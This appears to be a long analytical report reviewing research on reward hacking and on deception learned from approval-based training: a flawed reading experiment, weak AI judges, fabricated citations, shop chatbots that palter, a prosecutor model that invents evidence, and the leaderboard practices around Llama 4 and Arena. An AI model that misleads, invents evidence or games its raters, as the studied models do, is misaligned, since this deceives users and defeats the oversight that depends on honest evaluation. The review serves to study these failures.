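The missing passage changes what the reading results mean. The model's accuracy was about 52% before reinforcement learning and 50% after it, which is what guessing between two answers would produce. Wen and colleagues described their setup as "standard, innocuous practices", and contrasted it with experiments that deliberately provoke misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues consider the omission a major bug that any developer would want to fix, and say that Wen and colleagues' paper does not disclose it. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the trained model's inputs, so a reader could easily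 take this for shorthand.

To test training without these faults, Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They switched to Llama 3.1, which could handle the longer text. They also had the model reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations appeared in the passage. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. The model no longer showed reward hacking, in which a model scores better on a proxy while doing worse at the real task.

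### How much the repair explains

The repaired run combined a new model, new instructions and the restored text, so Chandna and colleagues ran a further check that removed only the text. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the full passage had helped, but the reward hacking did not return. In their summary, they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information. This check does not support such a strong claim, because the newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove the hacking even without the missing text.

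The result also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues looked for reward rising while accuracy fell. A model whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments become more convincing would not meet that definition, but it would still mislead more people. Only human evaluators could show whether this happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

No one knows how convincing the repaired model's mistakes are, either. Suppose people accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, the rate in the original study after training with the general reward. Since 28% of its answers are wrong, people would accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100. Before training, 51% of the same model's answers were wrong. If people accepted 46.7% of those, they would accept about 24 wrong answers in every 100. The trained model would then be more misleading when wrong but still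 safer to use.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings. They did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward, whose reward model had not seen the passages either. In programming, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. In their LessWrong post (2025), they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults accounted for most of the programming effect. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading results, but the programming result rests on ten evaluators and a training signal based on only two easy tests.

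Neither side discusses what the truth-rewarded run implies about the missing text. If that run used the same shortened passages, its rise in correctness means that the model being trained could still learn something useful from them when the reward favoured right answers. The text cut from the reward model's input would then matter more than the text cut from the trained model's input.

### The original team's reply

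In a reply included in the same LessWrong post, Wen's team says it intended the supervision to be flawed but did not intend the deception. The team never instructed the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. It argues that using an exploitable reward does not make an experiment a deliberate attempt to produce bad behaviour, since ordinary human preference data is exploitable too.

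They also argue that withholding the passage from the reward model is realistic. It imitates human raters, who do not have time to check a long article for every answer. Common training software also cuts off long texts, and although the leading laboratories can afford to avoid this, many smaller companies may not be able to.

The point about raters has some merit. An adult reading 240 words a minute would need about 15 minutes for an average passage, five times as long as the evaluators had. But even a hurried reader can search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier experiments that Wen's team cites had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have studied standard practice, because it defends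 the missing text as a deliberate choice that most readers would not have known about.

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions (the GPT-4o release of April 2025, discussed below, is a well-known case). They doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens with paid raters, or how large the effect is.

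### When persuasion pays

The two sets of results fit together if persuasion pays most when neither the model nor its judge can reach the truth. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right, t the probability that the judge accepts a right answer and f the false positive rate. The model's average reward is then

a × t + (1 − a) × f

If accuracy rises by x, the reward rises by x × (t − f). If wrong answers become more convincing and f rises by y, the reward rises by (1 − a) × y. With invented numbers, a 20-point improvement in each would be worth the following:

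| Situation | Reward for 20 points more accuracy | Reward for wrong answers 20 points more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge cannot check (t = f = 60%), half the answers right | 0 points | 10 points |
| Judge can check (t = 90%, f = 30%), half the answers right | 12 points | 10 points |
| Judge can check (t = 90%, f = 30%), three quarters right | 12 points | 5 points |

A judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones does not reward accuracy. Even with a careful judge, a model that cannot find the right answer can increase its reward only through persuasion. The original reading experiment had both problems, and the repaired version fixed them. The last row shows that a more accurate model gains less from persuasion, because it has fewer wrong answers to defend, but it still gains something.

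*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formally proves a related result. If raters see only part of what a model did, training on their preferences can reward the model for making its work look better than it was.

The judge can also have all the information and still lack the skill to use it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, with other AI models as judges. The judges saw the whole problem and the whole solution, though not the correct answer. For the smaller of the two models in training, 150 steps of training against judges of three sizes from the same family had these effects:

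| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

One wrong solution that the largest judge accepted is correct until the last step, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the smaller model ended at 32%, so the weakest judge caused the fall to 9%. The larger trained model gained about 5 points from being rewarded for correct answers but showed no clear benefit from any judge.

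In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed result with much stronger models at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics against a weaker Gemini judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Adding a second player that criticised each solution raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy from declining afterwards. The peak was 77.3% when the model was rewarded for correct answers instead. But the critic also learned to win by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its word count.

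Weak judges tend to err on the side of approval. In 14 of the 20 test conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the AI judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. These experiments make the mechanism more credible, but they tested AI judges on mathematics, so they cannot show how people would respond.

### Later evidence from people and citations

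No published study appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human experiment, with either the original code or the repaired version. The closest later comparison, *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. Its 162 participants, who reported medical training or clinical experience, answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis and could then change their answers.

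Two of the eight models were versions of the same one, from before and after training on preferences between pairs of answers. Both were right about half the time. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6.6% of cases with the earlier version and 3.2% with the later one. Changes for the better also fell, from 15.1% to 10.1%, so preference training seems to have made this model less persuasive in general. There were only about ten harmful changes with the earlier version and five with the later one, too few for a firm conclusion. But the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of preference training makes a model more misleading.

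Fake citations are similar to the invented quotations in the reading experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in models trained only to predict text to 56.7% in models trained further to be assistants. Asking the assistants for sources made them invent far more. Naboulsi also built an artificial judge that used only surface features of citations. It preferred the assistants' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

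A rater who counts sources without looking them up would make the same mistake. But Naboulsi did not change the reward during training, so the study cannot show that raters caused the fabrication. A model that is only trying to do what the user asks might also invent a source when it has no real one to cite. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but this did not happen. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven".

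### Where a buyer stands

A buyer watching a demonstration is in much the same position as the reward model in the original reading experiment. The buyer sees the question, the answer and the argument for it, but not the records that would show whether the answer is right. A hospital with patient records but no analysts is more like the human evaluators, who had the passage but not enough time to read it.

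Unlike the model in that experiment, a vendor can usually find out how often its product is wrong and improve it, unless the quality trap described earlier makes that unprofitable. Sales also exert weaker pressure than training, because a vendor may win or lose a few dozen contracts a year, while reinforcement learning adjusts a model using thousands of scored answers.

Training on human approval can also affect buyers indirectly, through public rankings. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use ratings like those from Chatbot Arena to train, evaluate and advertise their models. These ratings often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each comparison. If training has taught a model to win such votes with convincing mistakes, buyers will not be able to detect the problem from its high ranking, which may partly result from those mistakes.

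A buyer who can get the right answers is in a better position. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss hard science and logic questions with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the assistant that was always right far more than the one that was always wrong (67% of the time against 21%). Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better. A product trial in which nobody checks the answers could easily go the same way, although it would differ from five conversations about puzzles.

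## Models trained to win over simulated buyers

Wen and colleagues asked people whether an answer was right, but a customer has to decide whether to buy. Three teams have trained models on the reactions of simulated shoppers or jurors and checked whether the models became less honest as they became more persuasive. The AI in these experiments is the salesperson, not the product, so the results are only indirect evidence about how hospitals and governments buy AI. But the simulated customers share those buyers' main problem, which is that only the seller can see the facts.

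### A shop assistant that says yes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated online shop in which a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products of the same kind, such as televisions. The chatbot has a list of eight features for each product. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a particular screen resolution, but sees at most the prices, and so depends on the chatbot to find out which products meet it.

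The researchers trained two small open models from Meta as chatbots, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. A much larger Llama model played the customer. It compared pairs of conversations and chose the more satisfying one before it was told whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although a model replaced the human raters.

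Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then tested what the trained chatbots say about the cheapest of the three products. They varied a single fact, whether that product had the feature the customer required. The chatbot's list confirmed the feature in 1,200 conversations, ruled it out in another 1,200 and left it unspecified in the rest. The table shows how often the Llama 3 chatbot claimed that the product had the feature:

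| What the chatbot's list showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 changed in much the same way, ending at 79.1% for unspecified features and 70.9% for missing ones.

Before this training, when the Llama 3 chatbot said that a product had the feature, its list confirmed this 73% of the time (87.5 out of 87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8). Afterwards the figure was 39%, only slightly above the 33% chance of getting a confirmed feature by picking one of the test products at random.

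The chatbot had not simply forgotten the facts. The researchers asked it separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated an index of indifference to the truth:

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the chatbot's belief and what it told the customer. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs exactly, or always state the opposite, and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose from 0.38 to 0.67. The probability of a one-word answer is a rough measure of belief, as the paper acknowledges. A chatbot that had merely picked up the habit of saying yes would also get a high score, so the index is not evidence of a plan to deceive.

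### True statements that mislead

The paper's title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Liang and colleagues looked for four kinds of it:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent, appealing language with no useful content, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.
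- Weasel words are vague phrases that avoid a firm claim, such as "studies suggest" or "may help".
- Unverified claims are confident statements with no evidence behind them.

All four became more common in the shop as satisfaction rose. They also rose, though much less, in a broader test in which the trained model played 100 kinds of assistant, such as a financial adviser or a car seller:

| | Change in the shop | Change in the broader test |
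|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the top satisfaction rating | +48% | not reported |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% |

The paper does not specify whether these increases are in percentage points or relative. More than 80% of conversations got the top rating after training, so the share before training could have been about 32% if the increase was in percentage points, or about 54% if it was relative.

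One conversation shows how paltering works. A customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. The chatbot's product list shows the filter for vacuums at $363 and $302 but doesn't specify the filter type for one at $268. Before training, the chatbot recommends the $302 vacuum. After training, it recommends the $268 one as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement" and praises its bagless design. It mentions the $302 vacuum as another great option but doesn't say that this one is listed with the filter. A customer who checked the price and design against the product sheet would find no mistake.

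Paltering was also associated with the worst purchases. A purchase that met the buyer's requirement scored up to 1 point, with the most for the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Before training, conversations with paltering scored 0.49 points lower than those without it, after allowing for the other three behaviours. After training, the gap was 0.89 points. The gap for unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 before training and 0.53 after), and empty rhetoric had no clear effect at either stage. These are associations, so some of the paltering gap could be due to shops with no good product to recommend, where the chatbot had more reason to palter.

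The counts of the four behaviours are less reliable than the test of false claims, where the right answer is in the product list. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the conversations, and its instructions treated words like "might" and "could" as possible weasel words, though an honest assistant needs them too. The 1,200 people who labelled a sample barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, and always matched it when at least eight in ten people agreed.

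### Ratings before and after the outcome

In one test of the shop, Liang and colleagues had 200 real people shop with one of two Llama 3 chatbots. Each person rated the service, learned whether the product met their requirement, and rated the service again. They could then keep the product or return it. One chatbot had learned from ratings given before the outcome, and the other from ratings the simulated customer gave after finding out what it had bought. The researchers call the second method hindsight simulation.

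| | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. People who used the other chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The study had no group that used an untrained chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from training.

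Hindsight simulation works because the chatbot's words no longer affect the part of the rating that depends on the outcome. A chatbot can make a customer expect a good television, but it cannot change the simulated television that arrives. The researchers argue that the method helps even when the simulation contains errors, since the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The method requires someone to know, or at least model, what happens after the purchase. That is easy for a screen resolution, but developers would have much less to base the simulation on for a credence good.

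### Sales pitches and simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on which of two sales pitches a simulated customer chose, rather than on satisfaction with a whole conversation, as with the shop chatbots. The models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, each had about eight billion parameters. They wrote one-paragraph pitches for 1,024 electronic products from Amazon and were told to stay true to the product description. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, each of whom read two pitches for a product, gave their thoughts and chose one.

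The researchers used these reactions in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that pitch, and discarded the other. This method shows the model which pitch won but not why. In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each customer had thought of the two pitches, so it could learn which phrases attracted customers and which put them off.

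For the test, the models wrote pitches for another 1,024 products. The larger GPT-4o flagged pitches that it considered misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.91% | |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Llama, untrained | | 2.28% | |
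| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% | +14% |

One product was a case for a sports watch. The untrained model's pitch did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description.

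The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama won 56.3% of the choices, 6.3 points above half, and misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, which produced a win rate of 55.9%. The abstract's figures for a similar experiment on election campaigns also come from different models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen. The 6.3% measures a gain in share rather than in total sales, which could not rise because each simulated customer had to buy one of the two products.

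The relative changes make small differences look large. Qwen's 57% increase amounts to about 15 flagged pitches instead of 9, out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. In a second set of experiments, the untrained Qwen model's flagged rate was 1.17%, so the rate moved by half the reported increase without any training. Llama's 14% increase is even less certain. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and the whole increase comes from one round, because in the other two it flagged 2.54% both before and after training.

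The second set of experiments provides better support. El and Zou replaced the customers' short biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, and trained the models again. Misrepresentation rose for both models with both methods, and the largest rise was for Llama with text feedback (from 2.44% to 3.58%). It therefore rose in all eight comparisons across the two sets. The comparisons are not fully independent, because both methods are compared with the same untrained model, but their agreement is more convincing than any single percentage. However, disinformation in election speeches did not rise on average with the second audience.

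The rates are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o used criteria based on US consumer law to classify whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as contradicting the product description. Its classifications matched human labels for 18 of 20 pitches.

The researchers also tested whether the improvement in selling carried over to people. Thirty-eight participants compared 49 pairs of pitches, each with one pitch written by Llama before training and one written after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. The paper's significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each participant made about 24, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies.

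This human test does not show that misleading pitches sell better. If GPT-4o would flag 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, only about one of the 49 would have been misleading by its standard, far too few to produce the preference. Llama seems to have learned mainly to write more attractive pitches. Qwen's pitches drew more flags but did not sell better. These experiments therefore show a much weaker link between selling and deceiving than the abstract suggests.

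### A prosecutor rewarded for being believed

The effect was much larger when the reward depended on a listener's belief. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of 1,221 trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A Qwen model with four or eight billion parameters played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of the evidence. A larger Qwen model played a juror who could not see the list. The prosecutor made three speeches, and after each one the juror estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the rise in that probability over the trial, plus a small amount for using the right format. The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward included nothing for honesty.

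The researchers kept 100 trials for testing. With a sceptical juror, who started out 10% sure of guilt, the models invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The smaller model raised the juror's belief by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards, which left the juror about 96% sure of guilt. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, it cited a surveillance video from a pub, although the records end in 1913.

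Training with a sceptical juror made the problem worse. The smaller model invented evidence in nearly all trials after this training, compared with 73% after training with a neutral juror, who starts at 50%. The sceptical juror demands "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence", which the prosecutor often lacks but can invent because the juror cannot check it. A buyer who asks a vendor for stronger proof but cannot verify it could have a similar effect on a model that learns from the buyer's reactions.

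However, this juror was unusually easy to deceive, because its instructions state that the prosecutor is selective but that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. Few real buyers trust a salesperson that much, and fabricating evidence would be less rewarding if the listener sometimes caught it and lost trust.

The habit of inventing claims carried over to settings that the models had not trained on. In one, the model tries to persuade a buyer to view a house it is selling. The model is told whether the house is large or quiet and whether it has a garage, a basement and a back garden, though some of these facts may be missing. Both models invented substantially more claims after their courtroom training, and the larger one invented more than twice as many as before. They also invented more when playing a nutritionist advising a patient.

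### Why the reward did not favour honest tactics

Wei and colleagues listed 42 ways to persuade someone. They counted 31 as acceptable, including logical argument, praise and storytelling. The other 11 distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence, or put improper pressure on the listener, for example by dictating what to believe or misstating the burden of proof.

The researchers then examined 8,800 trials to see which tactics went with a higher final belief in guilt. Some cases are easier to win, and some instructions or models produce better speeches, so they first removed the average effect of each case, instruction and model. The tactics most strongly associated with success included inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and dictating the juror's belief, but also logical argument and anchoring, which means giving the listener an early reference point.

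Honest persuasion could therefore earn a high reward too, but two speeches that move the juror equally earn the same reward, whether or not the evidence they cite exists. Training reinforces any tactic the model tries that works. The model can invent a witness in every case, but it can make a strong logical argument only when the real evidence supports one. The paper suggests that training favours whichever successful tactics are easiest to find, but the analysis shows only associations and does not measure how easy each tactic was to find.

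### Recognising its own inventions

A model that invents evidence may know that its claim is false or may have lost track of what was on the evidence list. To find out which, the researchers collected invented claims from models at the beginning, middle and end of training. They showed each model the case, the evidence and a claim, and asked whether the claim was true. They asked once as a plain question and once mid-trial, with the judge interrupting to demand a truthful answer.

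The invented claims became more blatant over training, since late ones were easier to recognise as false than early ones. Yet models from late in training were worse than earlier models at recognising the same claims as false, and all the models did worse when asked in the middle of a trial. The researchers conclude that some inventions are deliberate and others come from honest confusion.

Asking a model plainly whether its claim is true gives better evidence of confusion than asking during the trial. During the trial, a model trained to win might call its own invention true because calling it false would weaken its case, and the test cannot distinguish this from a failure to detect the falsehood. A model may also correctly identify a claim as false when asked, without having assessed it while writing the speech. Asking a sales model to confirm its own claims is therefore a poor check for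 a buyer.

### What made the models more honest

Wei and colleagues compared several remedies. The table gives the change in the number of different forbidden tactics per trial:

| Remedy | Four-billion model | Eight-billion model | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the allowed and forbidden tactics in the instructions | −6.2% | −13.8% | Faded as persuasion training went on |
| Also train first on honest speeches by GPT-5.4 mini | −45.1% | −16.4% | Mostly faded |
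| List the tactics and penalise forbidden ones | −56.7% | −55.3% | Measured after 200 steps of training |
| Honest speeches, list and penalty together | −72.1% | −60.5% | Measured after 200 steps of training |

Instructions alone did not stop the models from using forbidden tactics. A model sometimes noted in its written reasoning which tactics the rules forbade, then used them in its speech anyway. Models taught to recognise invented claims became almost perfect at it but used about as many forbidden tactics as before, because they still had a reason to invent evidence.

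The penalty changed the reward itself:

reward = rise in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of kinds of forbidden tactic used

A kind of forbidden tactic is now worth using only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. If the model that checks for forbidden tactics misses half of them, the average penalty halves and the threshold falls to 15 points. The formula also penalizes each kind of tactic only once, however often it is used. A prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without a further penalty, which may be one reason why the penalty reduced improper pressure more than distortion of the facts.

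Training for honesty limited the gain in persuasion. The rise in the juror's belief grew by about 27% with the list and penalty, and by 31% and 48.5% for the two models that had also learned from honest speeches. With no penalty, it grew by 76% and 132%. But much of that larger gain came from invented evidence, so losing it hurts the prosecutor and helps the juror. A company that earns money from persuasion would still lose income, and its competitors might not accept the same loss.

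### Small models and automated judges

The models trained in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The 14-billion model, which Wei and colleagues added as a check, behaved much like the smaller ones. Stronger models can mislead people on a seller's behalf without special training. When Liang and colleagues told commercial models to serve both a user and a company with conflicting interests, unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wei and colleagues also cite a simulated business in which Claude Opus 5 used improper tactics to get lower prices from suppliers. These cases show that larger models are not always honest, but they don't show that rewarding a large model for persuasion would change it as much as it changed the small ones.

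The listeners in El and Zou's experiment were also mostly models, and some had odd biographies, including one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Real customers know things that are not in the pitch, share their experiences and return bad products. El and Zou point out that this could make a model less likely to invent facts.

In the courtroom experiment, the same Qwen model played the juror, identified forbidden tactics for the penalty and measured the final results. A prosecutor could therefore reduce its penalty by wording made-up claims in a way this model overlooks, and the reported improvement would then be too large. Doctoral students reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 trials, some of them from penalised prosecutors, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. That is reassuring, although they saw the model's verdicts before giving their own. The results looked similar when a model from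 another company, DeepSeek, played the juror.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one model's rate of deception was 21% before training. Training that favoured the business's interests raised it to only 23–25%, and training that favoured honesty lowered it to 17% or 18%. The size of the increase evidently depends on the task and on what the training rewards.

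Training can also make a model's falsehoods more convincing without making them more common. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured how firmly models commit to their answers. On questions that the model answered deceptively both before and after training on preferences, the share of very firm answers rose from 5% to 40% on one test and from 8% to 37% on another. The model's reported belief in its answers hardly changed. A buyer who takes a firm answer as a sign of knowledge would be easier to mislead after such training.

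## Two chatbot releases of April 2025 that pleased their raters

In April 2025, two companies released chatbots that people had rated highly, and both had to explain their releases within days. Meta advertised its Llama 4 model with a score that voters had given to a different version. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. Neither case shows directly how buying decisions shape a product, because the raters were members of the public, not procurement officers. But both chatbots were commercial products, unlike the shop assistants and prosecutors in the experiments.

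### How votes become a ranking

Meta's score came from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and also supplied the comparisons for Wen and colleagues' general reward model. The site and the company behind it, formerly LMArena, are now both called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote, and only votes on anonymous answers count towards the ranking.

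Counting wins alone would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that finds the scores that best fit all the votes together. On the usual scale, which comes from chess ratings,

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads its rival by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

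Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena became popular partly because older multiple-choice tests revealed little about how people use chatbots. Arena's visitors ask new questions every day, so a developer cannot simply train a model on the answers. Arena also produces a single number that fits into an announcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major laboratory uses the ranking and that Arena's paid evaluations bring in $100 million a year. Buyers should know that Arena earns money from companies it ranks, although this is not evidence that it favours them.

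Arena visitors vote for the answer they like, but people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they may miss errors. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI models, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer contained an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge has a commercial interest in this result, and its sample may not be typical, but if the figure is even roughly right, many votes are poor evidence of accuracy.

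### The Llama 4 that voters saw

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised the value for money of Maverick, the larger of the two downloadable models, and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

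People could not download the experimental version. Meta's sentence was accurate, but readers had to notice the word "experimental" and infer that the score did not apply to the version they could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the model correctly on the site and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. When The Verge asked, Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

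LMArena was more critical, saying in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have told people plainly that they were judging a model customised to appeal to human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge for themselves. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

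LMArena then tested the version that people could download, and it came 32nd. A company that chose Llama 4 for its second place would have installed a model that voters liked much less. The fall of 30 places can't be attributed to emoticons and formatting alone, because Meta may have changed other things too. It also doesn't show that the downloadable model was less accurate, and that model may have been better for a buyer who wanted short, plain answers.

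### Publishing the best of several scores

Besides customising a model, a developer can raise its score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed versions on the main Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Developers could see the results privately and did not have to publish them.

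Picking the best result raises the score even if all the versions are identical, because each score contains some luck. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point more wins is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale. After n votes, the win rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 50/√n percentage points. Leaving aside ties and errors in the opponents' scores, the standard error of a model's own score is therefore about

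347 / √n

This is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of two results is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, the best of ten 1.54, the best of 27 about 2.0 and the best of 50 about 2.25. A company that tests identical copies and publishes the highest score can expect to gain:

| Copies tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
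|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of this size can greatly change a model's rank. In mid-November 2026, Arena ranked Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 29th with 1,482, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). If 27 identical copies of a model received 1,000 votes each, the luckiest could expect to gain slightly more than the 21 points separating these two models. Even a real 21-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, so a buyer has little reason to care about it.

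Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

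### The Arena's reply

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company exploits this noise when it publishes its best result.

LMArena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. Singh and colleagues had reported from a simulation that testing ten versions could add about 100 points. LMArena replied that this figure depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough calculation above gives 14 points. The paper is also inconsistent, because elsewhere it gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, and in the same simulation testing 20 versions cannot produce a smaller gain than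 testing ten.

LMArena added that the gain disappears as new votes come in, because the luck that got the model chosen doesn't affect them. If a model has a 22-point advantage from luck after its first 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce it to about 7 points. By then, the company may already have advertised the first score.

New votes do not erase the advantage of testing many versions and publishing the best one if the versions differ in appeal. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests 27 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version receives 1,000 votes. The winner's published score would be about 46 points above the average version's. Around 11 of those points would be luck and would fade with more votes, but the other 35 would remain because voters prefer that version. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best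 model, and it does help buyers who share the voters' preferences. But if the winning version is popular because it makes mistakes confidently, voters will keep favoring it as more votes come in.

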